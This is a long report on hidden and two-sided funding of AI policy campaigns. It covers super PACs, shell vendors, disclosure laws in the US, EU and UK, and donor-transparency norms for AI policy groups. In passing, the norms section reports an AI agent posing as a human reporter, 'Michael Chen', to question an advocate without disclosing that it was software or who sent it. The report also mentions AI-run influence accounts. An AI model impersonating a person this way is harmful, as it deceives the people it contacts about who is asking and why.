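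The records of the second and third payments are much better. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the FEC that it began the year with $39.3 million, took in $25.2 million by the end of March and spent $13.4 million. But donors' names can become public after the ads run, because super PACs must report large ad purchases within a day or two but report their donors only periodically. Citation Needed's *Networks*, an online map of the two AI networks, at one point listed the three Public First super PACs as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. The missing donors were probably not due to be named until the next periodic report.

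Outsiders can learn more by combining sources. Koltai compared FEC filings with more than 300 online video ad campaigns in Google's public library of political ads. This method wouldn't find the influencer's video, because nobody paid Google to run it as an ad.

A payer can also put a limited liability company (LLC) anywhere in the chain. Delaware doesn't publish the names of an LLC's owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a law that would have made them report their owners to the federal government.

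### Where the two paths meet

Earlier cases mostly came out through records that the law didn't require anyone to publish.

| What broke the case open | Example | What it connected | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoenaed emails | Tigua casino | Both campaigns to the same two lobbyists | How much Reed knew |
| A platform's account data | Houston rallies | Both pages to one company | Who stood behind the company, which took other evidence |
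| An AI provider's account data | Uncle Spam | Posts for and against tariffs to one team | Who paid the team |
| A pitch to a reporter | Build American AI's influencers | One campaign to its agency and client | Whether the agency had other clients in the AI debate |
| Leaked documents | Koios | Fake accounts to the firm that managed them | Who paid for the later posts about Nvidia |
| Campaign filings | The AI super PACs | Ads for both parties to a few donors | The donors behind Public First Action |
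| An admission | "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer" | Multiple anonymous accounts to one vendor | Who approved the posts |

The first three connected opposing campaigns because the records came from someone who had dealt with both. Emails are also the best evidence of motive, since people explain to their colleagues in them what they are doing. Account data identifies the team but not who hired it.

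To prove that one payer funded both sides, an investigator has to trace each side's money back to that payer, which is much harder than exposing one front group. Suppose three payments separate the payer from each campaign, and the investigator is 90% sure of each payment. If the uncertainties are independent, the investigator can be about 73% sure who funded one campaign but only about 53% sure that the same payer funded both.

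Investigators often have to rely on weaker clues, such as a shared address. Lead Left PAC, a super PAC that appeared shortly before the 2026 primaries, spent over $2.4 million on ads in Democratic races and timed its reports to keep its donors' names from voters until after they voted. According to NOTUS, its address was a virtual mailbox at a Staples shop, and its website's metadata mentioned WinRed, the leading Republican fundraising platform. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* cites media reports that Republican-affiliated groups may have funded the PAC to help Democrats who would be easier to beat in November.

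If those groups also backed the Republican candidates, they were funding both sides of the same races. Their money would have helped real Democratic candidates, at least until the primary ended, so this would be closer to two-sided funding than a false-flag account is. But the contest was over seats, not a policy, and the claim is still an allegation. A web designer who usually works for Republicans might have reused an old template that contained the WinRed code.

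A clue that two opposing groups share a hidden funder is weaker evidence if it also appears often among groups that don't. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 pairs of opposing groups have a hidden funder in common, and that 30 of those 50 pairs also share a vendor. If 5% of the other 9,950 pairs share a vendor too, about 498 pairs without a hidden common funder will show the same clue. Finding a shared vendor therefore raises the chance of a hidden common funder from 0.5% to about 6%, which is enough to justify asking for the vendor's invoices but too low to support an accusation.

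### Eighteen million fake comments

The 2017 dispute over "net neutrality" shows how easily an investigator could go wrong. The Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and received more than 22 million public comments. *Fake Comments* (New York Attorney General, 2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, with millions on each side.

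More than 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repeal. The country's largest broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign to make repeal look popular. Their contractors hired marketing firms that were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards. Several firms instead fabricated people's consent and submitted comments in their names.

About 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, using software and made-up names. The investigators couldn't identify who was behind most of the rest.

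An industry had paid for one set of comments, and a student with no connection to the industry had produced most of the other. The attorney general's staff could tell the two sets apart because they also had internal emails, invoices and bank records. Someone with only the comments could have made a decent case for a single culprit, since both sets were huge, arrived in the same proceeding, and used automation and false identities.

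Even a complete record of the payments in this case would have shown only who funded the comments, not who decided to forge them. The broadband companies had secretly paid for a campaign that was supposed to represent real supporters, but most of the support was fabricated. The investigators found no evidence that the companies knew their contractors' subcontractors were faking consent, though the companies had ignored warning signs.

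### The Delaware companies

The best-known legal complaint about AI political money concerns the third and fourth payments in the chain. On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked the FEC to investigate Think Big and American Mission, the Democratic and Republican arms of Leading the Future. Think Big had paid about $6.5 million, or 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

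The two Delaware companies were both registered on 30 October 2025, and neither had a website. Lantern had no other known political client, and Summit's only other known one was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funded. Yet according to the super PACs' reports, the companies supplied almost everything a campaign needs. Lantern's services included polling, television advertising, direct mail and "community media engagement".

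A super PAC must name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but it usually doesn't have to name its vendors' subcontractors. That exception comes from advice the FEC gave Walter Mondale's presidential campaign in 1983. The commission relied on the facts that Mondale's media firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that the vendors Lantern and Summit meet none of these conditions, and that the super PACs should therefore have named the businesses that did the work.

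The complaint's precedents show why someone might want to hide a vendor. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, used a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. He paid it through his media firm to keep the company's name out of his reports. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator, Kent Sorenson, for his support. Both campaigns settled with the FEC.

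In those cases the firm in the middle had nothing to do with the work it was paying for. Lantern and Summit might have hired and supervised the subcontractors themselves, which would make them real vendors, though unusual ones. This distinction could decide the case. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, partly because they thought a committee had to report its vendor's subcontractors only if the vendor was "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center disputes that reading and has challenged the dismissal in court. The AI super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they follow campaign finance law, according to Bloomberg Government.

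The complaint doesn't allege that anyone hid a donor. Campaign Legal Center suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid criticism for opposing AI regulation or for working with both parties. Still, vendors' names would help anyone looking for two-sided funding. If the same small agency appeared in both AI networks' reports, a reporter could at least contact it.

### A commission that couldn't investigate

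As of 7 December 2026, the FEC had been unable to open an investigation into the complaint, because opening one takes four votes and the six-seat commission had only two members. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that the commission had been short of members for 19 months, the longest such shortage in its history, and had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases. About a third were approaching the five-year deadline for civil penalties.

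The Senate had scheduled a vote for that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who looked likely to be confirmed. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a committee had approved them along party lines six days earlier. They would join two Democrats.

Four members are enough to hold meetings, but all four would then have to agree to any investigation. A single commissioner who took the narrow view of the MAGA PAC case could stop the complaint about Lantern and Summit. The deadline isn't urgent. American Mission began buying election ads in December 2025, so the commission would have until about the end of 2030 to seek penalties for the earliest purchases.

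The FEC's staff kept publishing reports throughout, so people could still see who had given money to Leading the Future, but there was no longer a risk of a penalty for leaving something out. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* argues that a working commission won't be enough because the rules have gaps. Issue One, which campaigns for stricter rules, wants Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before election day.

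### Giving in someone else's name

Federal law also forbids making a political donation in another person's name. A company that secretly gave $1 million to each of two opposing super PACs, through two shell companies that existed only to pass the money on, would break this law twice.

The hard part is proving that a shell company was only passing money on. Campaign Legal Center has accused a Delaware corporation called Ardleigh Impact of hiding the real source of more than $2.5 million given to six political committees. If Ardleigh had earned the money or raised it for business purposes, it could lawfully have donated the money. An investigator would need to show that someone gave Ardleigh the money to donate.

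It can be hard to tell whether a nonprofit is a straw donor. If a company tells a nonprofit to pass its gift on to a particular super PAC, the nonprofit arguably is one. If the company gives money for "general support" and the nonprofit's board later chooses the super PAC, the nonprofit probably isn't one, even if everyone involved could guess where the money would go.

### Lobbyists' reports

Most policy fights take place outside elections, where campaign finance law doesn't apply. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who are paid to contact federal officials. A lobbying firm must register each client within 45 days and file publicly searchable reports every quarter on its fees and the bills it worked on.

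Lobbyists don't have to disclose their position on a bill, so a search for an AI bill would find every registered client that lobbied on it without distinguishing supporters from opponents. The search would also find a firm with two clients interested in the same bill, but a reporter would have to ask whether the clients wanted different things.

The law is weaker on hidden payers. A client must name another organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter only if that organisation also takes an active part in planning, supervising or controlling the lobbying. A company that funds a group but takes no part in its lobbying, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model of astroturf, doesn't have to be named. The law also doesn't cover campaigns that urge the public to contact officials.

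### Foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires much more. Anyone in the United States who does political or public relations work for a foreign principal must normally register with the Justice Department within ten days. According to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century*, agents must also report their activities every six months, label the material they distribute and file copies of it within 48 hours. Foreign principals include companies and private individuals as well as governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) stresses that the act doesn't ban any activity and only requires people to disclose it.

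If a Chinese company hired two American firms to argue opposite sides of an AI bill and both registered, anyone could find both firms by searching for the company's name. No other federal law would expose two-sided funding so directly. But a principal that wants secrecy will look for agents who don't register or who never work in the United States. The act wouldn't apply to the operators of Uncle Spam if they worked from China.

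The Justice Department has changed direction on enforcement several times. In February 2025, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage and disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, according to *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* by Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues. Her memo applied to both FARA and section 951, the separate law on agents of foreign governments at issue in the case against the Uhuru Movement's leaders. FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update* reports that in September of that year, the president issued a memorandum directing agencies to look for FARA violations by nongovernmental organisations and by Americans with close foreign ties.

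Some prosecutions continued. FARA.us reported that on 1 May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman, of failing to register and of conspiring to violate the act. In September the department publicly warned that undisclosed agents could face civil and criminal penalties. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) describes enforcement as relatively limited over the previous year, while Cohen, Petersen and Burbage's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* calls the department increasingly aggressive. Both are law firm bulletins for potential clients, who are more likely to buy legal advice if they fear enforcement.

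The act may also get narrower. In August 2026 the department announced that it planned to finish a long revision of its FARA regulations, but gave no date. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the new rule should widen the exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use and clarify how to label digital material. Agents of a foreign company can already avoid FARA in many cases by registering under the lobbying law, which requires much less of them. Wider exemptions would benefit a foreign chip company that wanted to hide its role in a campaign as well as one with ordinary commercial interests.

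### Arizona follows the money back

In 2022, 72% of Arizona voters approved the Voters' Right to Know Act. It requires anyone who spends more than $50,000 on media in a statewide campaign, or $25,000 in another race, to name the original source of contributions above $5,000. Ballotpedia's *Arizona Campaign Finance Sources Disclosure Initiative (2022)* explains that the original source is the person or business that earned the money.

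Suppose a company gives $100,000 to each of two nonprofits, and the nonprofits pass the money to committees on opposite sides of a ballot measure about AI. Under a rule like the federal one, each committee would list a different nonprofit. In Arizona, the nonprofits would have to tell the committees where the money came from, and both committees would list the company. Arizona's act also forbids structuring transactions to avoid the rules, for instance by splitting one gift into many small ones.

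The main objection is that tracing may expose people who never chose to fund political ads. Someone might give $10,000 to a charity for its general work, and the charity might pass the money to another group that buys such ads. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation v. Meyer* raises this objection about people who knew nothing of the ads they supposedly supported. The act partly addresses it by requiring a group to tell donors that it may spend their money on campaign media and to let them opt out. The objection is much weaker for large donors who follow how their money is used, as a principal who secretly funds both sides certainly does.

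The law is in force. In June 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) rejected most of a challenge by two nonprofits and two anonymous donors, including their argument that the law was invalid in all cases. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the plaintiffs may still argue that applying the law to them violates the state constitution's free speech guarantee. Holtzman Vogel's *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed* presents the ruling as a victory for donors because the court treated Arizona's constitution as protecting speech independently. In a separate federal case, *Americans for Prosperity v. Meyer*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona dismissed a First Amendment challenge in 2024, and the challengers appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

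That court has already let San Francisco keep enforcing a similar rule, which requires some political ads to name a committee's top donors and the top donors to those donors. Graber (2023) wrote the opinion, *No on E v. David Chiu*, and the full court declined to rehear the case.

Arizona's act covers campaign media, which does not include lobbying for or against a bill. It would therefore not expose a company that paid groups on both sides of a bill in the state legislature.

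### Ads in Europe, agents in Britain and briefs in court

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, covers paid messages meant to influence a legislative or regulatory process, an election or a referendum, including messages from paid influencers. Each ad must carry a label naming its sponsor. A longer notice must identify whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, give the amount spent, and state whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU.

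If one company controlled groups on both sides of an EU bill, the notices on each group's ads would have to name the company. They wouldn't have to name a company that only gave the groups money, because a donor doesn't necessarily control the recipient. Google and Meta have stopped selling political ads in the EU, partly because they considered the regulation unworkable. Honest campaigns have lost a cheap way to reach people, and researchers have lost ad records they might have studied, while fake accounts can operate as before.

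Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme started on 1 July 2025. People who agree to carry out political influence activities in the UK at a foreign power's direction must register within 28 days. A stricter tier, which began with Russia and Iran, covers nearly all activities directed by the listed states. The scheme is narrower than FARA in one way, because an ordinary foreign company isn't a "foreign power". An American AI company could hire British campaigners on both sides of a bill without anyone having to register.

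Court cases offer another way to argue both sides, because groups that aren't parties to a case can submit their own arguments in amicus briefs. The federal rule for appeals courts already requires these groups to disclose whether a party, or anyone other than the group's own members and lawyers, paid for the brief, but it doesn't cover gifts to the group's general budget. An amendment published for comment in 2024 would require a group to disclose if a party had supplied at least a quarter of its revenue in the previous financial year. The amendment was scheduled to take effect on 1 December 2026 if the Supreme Court adopted it and Congress didn't block it.

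The table shows how each rule would apply to a company that secretly pays one group to support an AI bill and another to oppose it.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it expose the company? |
|---|---|---|
| US campaign finance law | In force, but with no new investigations since spring 2025 | Only if the company gave directly to super PACs, or paid for election ads |
| Lobbying Disclosure Act | In force | Only if the company helped to run the groups' lobbying |
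| FARA | In force, with few criminal cases | Only if the company was foreign and its agents worked in the US and registered |
| Arizona's original-source law | In force, with one challenge continuing | No for a bill, but yes for a ballot measure |
| EU political advertising regulation | In force | Only if the groups bought ads about an EU measure and the company controlled them |
| UK foreign influence register | In force | Only if the company was acting for a foreign power |
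| Federal amicus rule | In force, with an amendment scheduled for 1 December | Only if the dispute reached an appeals court and the company paid for the briefs |

### What the Constitution allows

Congress could not simply order every American advocacy group to publish its donors. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, which was fighting segregation there. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats and violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could keep the list private, because people may be too frightened to join a group if the state can expose them.

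The Court has been more willing to accept disclosure requirements for elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it upheld a law requiring campaigns to name their donors because voters have an interest in knowing who is paying. It allowed for exceptions when a group can show a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats or reprisals.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) made broad disclosure rules harder to defend. California required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The state promised to keep the lists confidential but had accidentally put many of them online. It said it needed the lists to investigate fraud, yet it rarely used them for that. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three because it wasn't narrowly tailored to the state's purpose. A follow-up order from the Ninth Circuit, *Americans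 for Prosperity Foundation v. Rob Bonta* (2021), lists the outside parties that had filed briefs in the case, including Alabama, which by then was on the donors' side.

A disclosure rule can survive *Bonta* if it requires less information and the state has a clear use for it. Arizona's law applies only to groups that spend a lot on campaign media, and they have to disclose only their larger donors. The California rule struck down in *Bonta* covered tens of thousands of charities every year, most of which had nothing to do with politics.

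Disclosure about lobbying falls between these cases. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law and read it as covering pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". That decision gives Congress some support for requiring large paid campaigns about a bill to name their main funders. But *Harriss* is older than *NAACP v. Alabama*, and the justices who decided *Bonta* might want proof that the rule was no broader than necessary.

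A donor who secretly pays both sides also has a reason to fear exposure, but it would be hard to persuade a court that the two groups' anger is a reprisal like those the NAACP's members faced. The donor would be at risk mainly from people who had believed the donor was on their side, rather than from people who hated the donor's cause.

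## Funding-disclosure norms for AI policy groups

These rulings don't stop a group from voluntarily naming its donors, and many AI policy groups already name some of theirs. But they usually leave out how much of the budget each donor supplies, which is the figure a reader would most want.

### What the groups publish now

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, is unusually open about its funding. Its *Funders* list shows donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with a date and an exact sum. The largest, $22.7 million, came from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The listed donations total roughly $50 million, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also names AI companies it has worked with, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but does not disclose what they paid.

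Epoch AI doesn't lobby. Groups that do campaign for particular policies tend to name their donors without saying how much each gave. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* identifies the programmer Vitalik Buterin as the institute's largest donor by far, and Elon Musk as the funder of its first grants. Encode's *Donate* lists seven foundations and other nonprofits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) that works on AI policy, names three organisations and five individuals in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*.

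| Group | Donors it names | Sums | What it refuses, or conditions on its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those who gave $70,000 or more | Nearly all | Prefers partners who leave it full editorial independence |
| Future of Life Institute | A few, including the largest | No | Refuses AI companies and governments |
| Encode | Seven organisations | No | Refuses corporations, foreign governments and executives of leading AI companies |
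| ARI | Three organisations, five individuals | No | Refuses for-profit companies and non-US sources |
| Leading the Future | All, as the law requires | Yes | None known |
| Public First Action | None, though Anthropic announced its own gifts | Only Anthropic's | Anthropic barred the use of its first $20 million in federal elections |
| Build American AI | None, though Leading the Future funds it | No | None known |

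When a policy group doesn't disclose the size of a grant, readers can sometimes find it in the funder's records. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* lists a grant of $3 million over two years, an amount that ARI's own page doesn't give. That $1.5 million a year would be half the budget of a group that spends $3 million annually, but a tenth of the budget of one that spends $15 million.

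Groups also differ in whose money they refuse. The Midas Project turns down money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. Encode has a similar rule about executives but has accepted gifts from ordinary employees of all the leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute won't take Anthropic's money, but Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, sits on the institute's board and has donated to it. The institute discloses his role.

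The Partnership on AI, which technology companies helped to found, takes corporate money. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, it accepts this money as general support so that no company can buy influence over a particular programme. That is a sensible rule, but a company can still stop giving.

Some groups name most of their donors but not a few of the large ones. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, but two of the entries are anonymous cryptocurrency investors, one of whom gave in 2026.

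Public First Action is more secretive, although its website lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out the irony in April 2026. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had openly given $500,000 to the network, told Transformer that hiding some donors behind a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". Build American AI and Innovation Council Action don't name their donors either.

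The backers of the industry's older trade associations are often easier to identify. TechNet, for example, announced that OpenAI and Scale AI had joined. An official can't learn from a membership list which member wanted a particular clause, but can see that the association represents companies.

### How think tank ratings work

Outside raters have assessed think tanks for years, and AI policy groups could borrow the raters' standards. Transparify, one such rater, trained university graduates to search think tanks' websites as an interested citizen might. On Think Tanks' *What do we rate?* explains that a five-star think tank had to list all its donors, with the amount and source of the money for particular projects. For four stars, a think tank could sort donors above $5,000 into at least four funding brackets.

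Transparify gave no stars to think tanks that kept every donor secret. It rated some others even lower, as "deceptive". LSE (2017) describes these as organisations that seem to disclose a lot while hiding major donors who might embarrass them.

The Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, runs a tracker with similar rules. It awards one star each for publishing a donor list, updating it every year, and naming every donor of $10,000 or more. Disclosing exact sums earns two more stars, while sorting donations into at least four ranges earns one. Epoch AI would probably get four of the five stars, because it doesn't name people who gave between $10,000 and $70,000. ARI and Encode would get at most three.

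American think tanks generally do badly on funding disclosure. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (On Think Tanks, 2025), by a co-author of a Quincy Institute study, reports that 18 of the top 50 disclose nothing about their funding. In a separate survey, 35% of the North American think tanks that replied disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa.

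These schemes would catch some secret funders but could miss one who funds both sides. Transparify allowed some anonymous gifts as long as a think tank disclosed the sources of more than 85% of its money, according to *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations*. A group with a $2 million budget could therefore take almost $300,000 from one anonymous donor and still count as transparent, and so could an opposing group with the same budget and the same donor.

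The raters also mostly look only at a group's direct donors. Transparify's *What is think tank transparency?* rules out examining whether donors are open about their own money. The British scheme Who Funds You?, which grades think tanks from A to E*, doesn't normally investigate funders either, though it may consider evidence that someone used an opaque structure. If one company paid two opposing groups through two different foundations, both groups could publish complete donor lists and earn top marks.

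The raters also cannot check most of what they read. In its *FAQs*, Who Funds You? begins its answer with "We don't" when asked how it knows that organisations are telling the truth.

### Six possible norms

The rating schemes support one of the six norms below, publicly disclosing major donors. The other five are inferences from the cases of hidden funding, though a few have partial precedents.

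**AI policy groups should name their original funder, not just an intermediary, when they first ask for an endorsement.** The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition could have met this norm by adding one sentence about OpenAI's money to its outreach emails.

**AI policy groups should publish their major donors and each one's share of the budget.** The raters ask for names and amounts, but not shares. A group could list everyone who supplies more than 5% of its income. A percentage threshold works better than a fixed sum for small groups, because $20,000 is a tenth of a $200,000 budget but trivial to the Future of Life Institute, which spent $46.2 million in 2025.

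**Declaring grants to opposing sides of the same bill** would be the duty of funders, who are often the only people who know about both grants. Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, would have had to disclose that it backed groups on both sides of Illinois's SB 315. A foundation that funds both sides to improve the debate could say so in the same announcement. Transparify and Who Funds You? urge funders to insist that recipients be open, but a funder could follow that advice and still not disclose its own conflicting grants.

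One disclosure norm would have consultants tell each client, before signing a contract, about any work for the other side. The closest precedent is the Senate Indian Affairs Committee's advice that tribes write conflict-of-interest protections into their contracts. The consultant might not have to name the other client, because "we also work for an opponent of this bill" is enough of a warning. A private warning wouldn't inform the public, so consultants who run public campaigns should also publish their client lists.

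**Sponsors would take responsibility for what their contractors post for them.** They would publish a list of the accounts that contractors run for them, and their contracts would forbid unlisted accounts. The complaint about Leading the Future's Delaware vendors, which Bloomberg Government reported, makes a narrower demand for the names of the companies that did the work. Those names wouldn't tell the reader of an anonymous post who was behind it.

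**AI agents should be identified as AI, along with whoever they act for.** "Michael Chen", the invented reporter at Acutus, should have told Nathan Calvin that it was software and who had sent it. Disclosing the sender matters more, because from a label that only disclosed the use of AI, Calvin could not have judged why anyone was asking about a bill in Tennessee.

### Would they have worked?

The table applies each norm to five earlier cases. It assumes that people acting under their own names would have complied and that people using false identities would not. The first assumption is generous in Jack Abramoff's case. Each entry shows whether the norm would have revealed the payer or the conflict of interest, to whom, and whether in time.

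| Norm | Houston rallies | Tigua casino | Parents and Kids coalition | Build American AI vendor's accounts | Pro-Nvidia network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder named in first request | No | Yes, to the pastors, before the casino closed | Yes, to child-safety groups, before they signed | No, the accounts sought no endorsements | No |
| Major donors published | No | Perhaps, to the public, but probably too late | Yes, but only to groups that looked | No, a donor list wouldn't mention the accounts | No |
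| Grants to both sides declared | No | No, each tribe funded one side | No, there was only one proposal | No, both accounts served one side | No |
| Conflicting clients declared | No | Yes, to the Tigua, before they paid | No known conflict | No known conflict | No |
| Sponsors answer for accounts | No | No accounts involved | No accounts involved | Yes, to readers, if the sponsor knew of the accounts | No |
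| AI agents identified | No | No agents involved | No known agents | No known agents | No |

Only five of the 30 combinations are a yes, two of them with conditions. The norms do nothing about Houston, the only real case of two-sided funding among the five cases, because the Internet Research Agency was already lying about who it was. The same is true of the pro-Nvidia network, whose client is still unknown.

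The Tigua would have benefited most from disclosure. If Abramoff and Scanlon had told the tribe in February 2002 that they had just helped close its casino, it would surely have kept its $4.2 million. The warning would have come too late to save the casino. Telling the pastors earlier who was paying probably wouldn't have saved it either, since they had little influence on the courts.

In the coalition's case, a state filing already listed OpenAI. Including the same fact in an email would have been easy and would have reached the people who needed it. This suggests that AI policy groups should care as much about where they disclose a funder as about whether they do.

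Build American AI would have had more trouble complying. If its vendor created "John Doomer" without telling anyone, the account wouldn't have been on a published list. The norm would then have mattered only after Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston exposed it. Build American AI could not have used the vendor as an excuse, and the prospect of taking the blame might have made it supervise the vendor more closely from the start.

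### What silence would mean

Voluntary disclosure norms mainly bind people who are willing to follow them. They can still help officials assess those who aren't, because officials can infer more from a group's refusal to name its donors when most honest groups name theirs.

Suppose an official deals with 100 groups, ten of which have a sponsor they want to hide. At first, 60 of the 90 honest groups publish their donors and the ten never do, so a quarter of the 40 silent groups are hiding a sponsor. If the norm spreads until 81 of the honest groups publish, more than half of the 19 groups still silent are hiding one. The official still can't tell which ones, but has a good reason to ask the silent groups who funds them.

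This works less well if some of the dishonest groups publish misleading lists. If five of the ten do so, the number of silent groups falls to 14, and about 36% of those are hiding something. About 6% of the published lists are then false, and the official may trust published lists more than before. This is a good reason to rank deceptive groups below silent ones, as Transparify did.

The norm also has no effect unless someone reacts when a group doesn't disclose its funders. Who Funds You? argues that this is mainly up to the journalists, civil servants and politicians who listen to think tanks. It adds that a journalist who calls an open group "industry-funded" shouldn't repeat a secretive group's claim to be "independent". At the moment the open group gets the unflattering label, which gives groups a reason not to disclose.

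Legislative staff could ask every group that requests a meeting on an AI bill who supplies most of its money, and whether that donor also funds anyone on the other side. Many groups wouldn't know the answer to the second question, which would give them a reason to ask the donor. A donor nobody asks can keep this hidden without lying, but one who is asked would have to answer, refuse or lie, and a written lie could help investigators later.

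### Harassment, cost and guilt by association

Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. InfluenceWatch cites an article by Lawson Bader of DonorsTrust, a fund that passes on gifts to conservative groups, titled "Donor Disclosure Is Code for Donor-Based Discrimination". The fear extends beyond conservatives. Someone who works at an AI company and gives $500 to Encode might reasonably worry about a manager finding out, and the attack on Sam Altman's property suggests that being known for a role in the AI debate can be dangerous.

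Setting a high threshold for naming donors deals with most privacy concerns. Epoch AI and MIRI don't name small donors, and Encode describes its donors at AI companies only as "rank-and-file employees". On Think Tanks accepts that think tanks in authoritarian countries may have legitimate reasons for secrecy, but argues that most in North America don't. The hardest case is a large donor facing a specific threat. A group could withhold that donor's name but publish the gift's share of its budget and the reason for the secrecy.

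Two opposing groups could also check for a common donor without publishing their donor lists. Each would give its list to the same accountant, who would report only whether a name appeared on both. Both groups have reason to do this, because neither wants to be part of someone else's scheme. The check would miss a donor who used different intermediaries, unless the accountant could also ask those intermediaries where their money came from.

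Disclosure also takes time, and Encode had only three full-time employees when OpenAI demanded its records. But a list of major donors is short, and a group has to know who they are anyway. After Transparify's 2018 report, two Macedonian research institutes contacted Transparify to point out what they had already published online, and both received five stars, according to Transparify's *Featured Five-Star Transparency*. If those institutes could publish this information, a well-funded group in Washington can too.

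The more serious drawback is probably that the list reveals dependence on a single donor. Epoch AI's readers can see that one donor has provided nearly all its grants, and some will trust it less for that. A group that is just as dependent but publishes nothing avoids the criticism. This is unfair to Epoch AI, but the remedy is to expect the other group to disclose its funding too.

A donor list that gives only names can also mislead people. Encode names the Future of Life Institute as a funder, and the institute names Musk as an early donor, so a hostile reader could claim that Musk's money is behind Encode. But Musk paid for an academic grant programme about a decade ago, the institute has received more than 1,800 donations since, and it now refuses money from Musk's AI company. Adding dates and budget shares to the list would make it obvious how weak the connection is.

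Employers' names are no more reliable. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' political donations put them on the same side as Anthropic, OpenAI's direct competitor. Someone who sorted those donations by employer could easily conclude that OpenAI was secretly funding both its president's campaign and its rival's.

### OpenAI's demands for its critics' records

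A demand for disclosure can also be a way to punish critics. In 2025, Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had become a competitor, was suing over the company's plan to restructure its business, which several nonprofits also opposed. At least seven of OpenAI's nonprofit critics received subpoenas in the case, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

OpenAI's stated purpose was close to that of the disclosure norms. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the company's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said it wanted to know who had funded the groups and whether those funders owned stakes in its competitors. This was a fair question, because a competitor in a lawsuit worth billions could gain from a friendly charity that seemed independent.

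The company's evidence was sometimes very thin. It suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) because the group's chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

OpenAI also complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission about CANI, which had supported a bill that could have obstructed the restructuring. OpenAI accused CANI of breaking state lobbying laws and having hidden ties to Musk, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*, which relays a Politico report. The groups that OpenAI pursued denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

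Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the nine requests that OpenAI sent Encode. Some were about Musk, including one for records of any donation from him. In another, OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with dates and amounts. In a third, it asked for all documents and communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode supported and legislators were still debating.

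Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. If OpenAI had asked Encode only about its funders and Musk, he wrote, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith".

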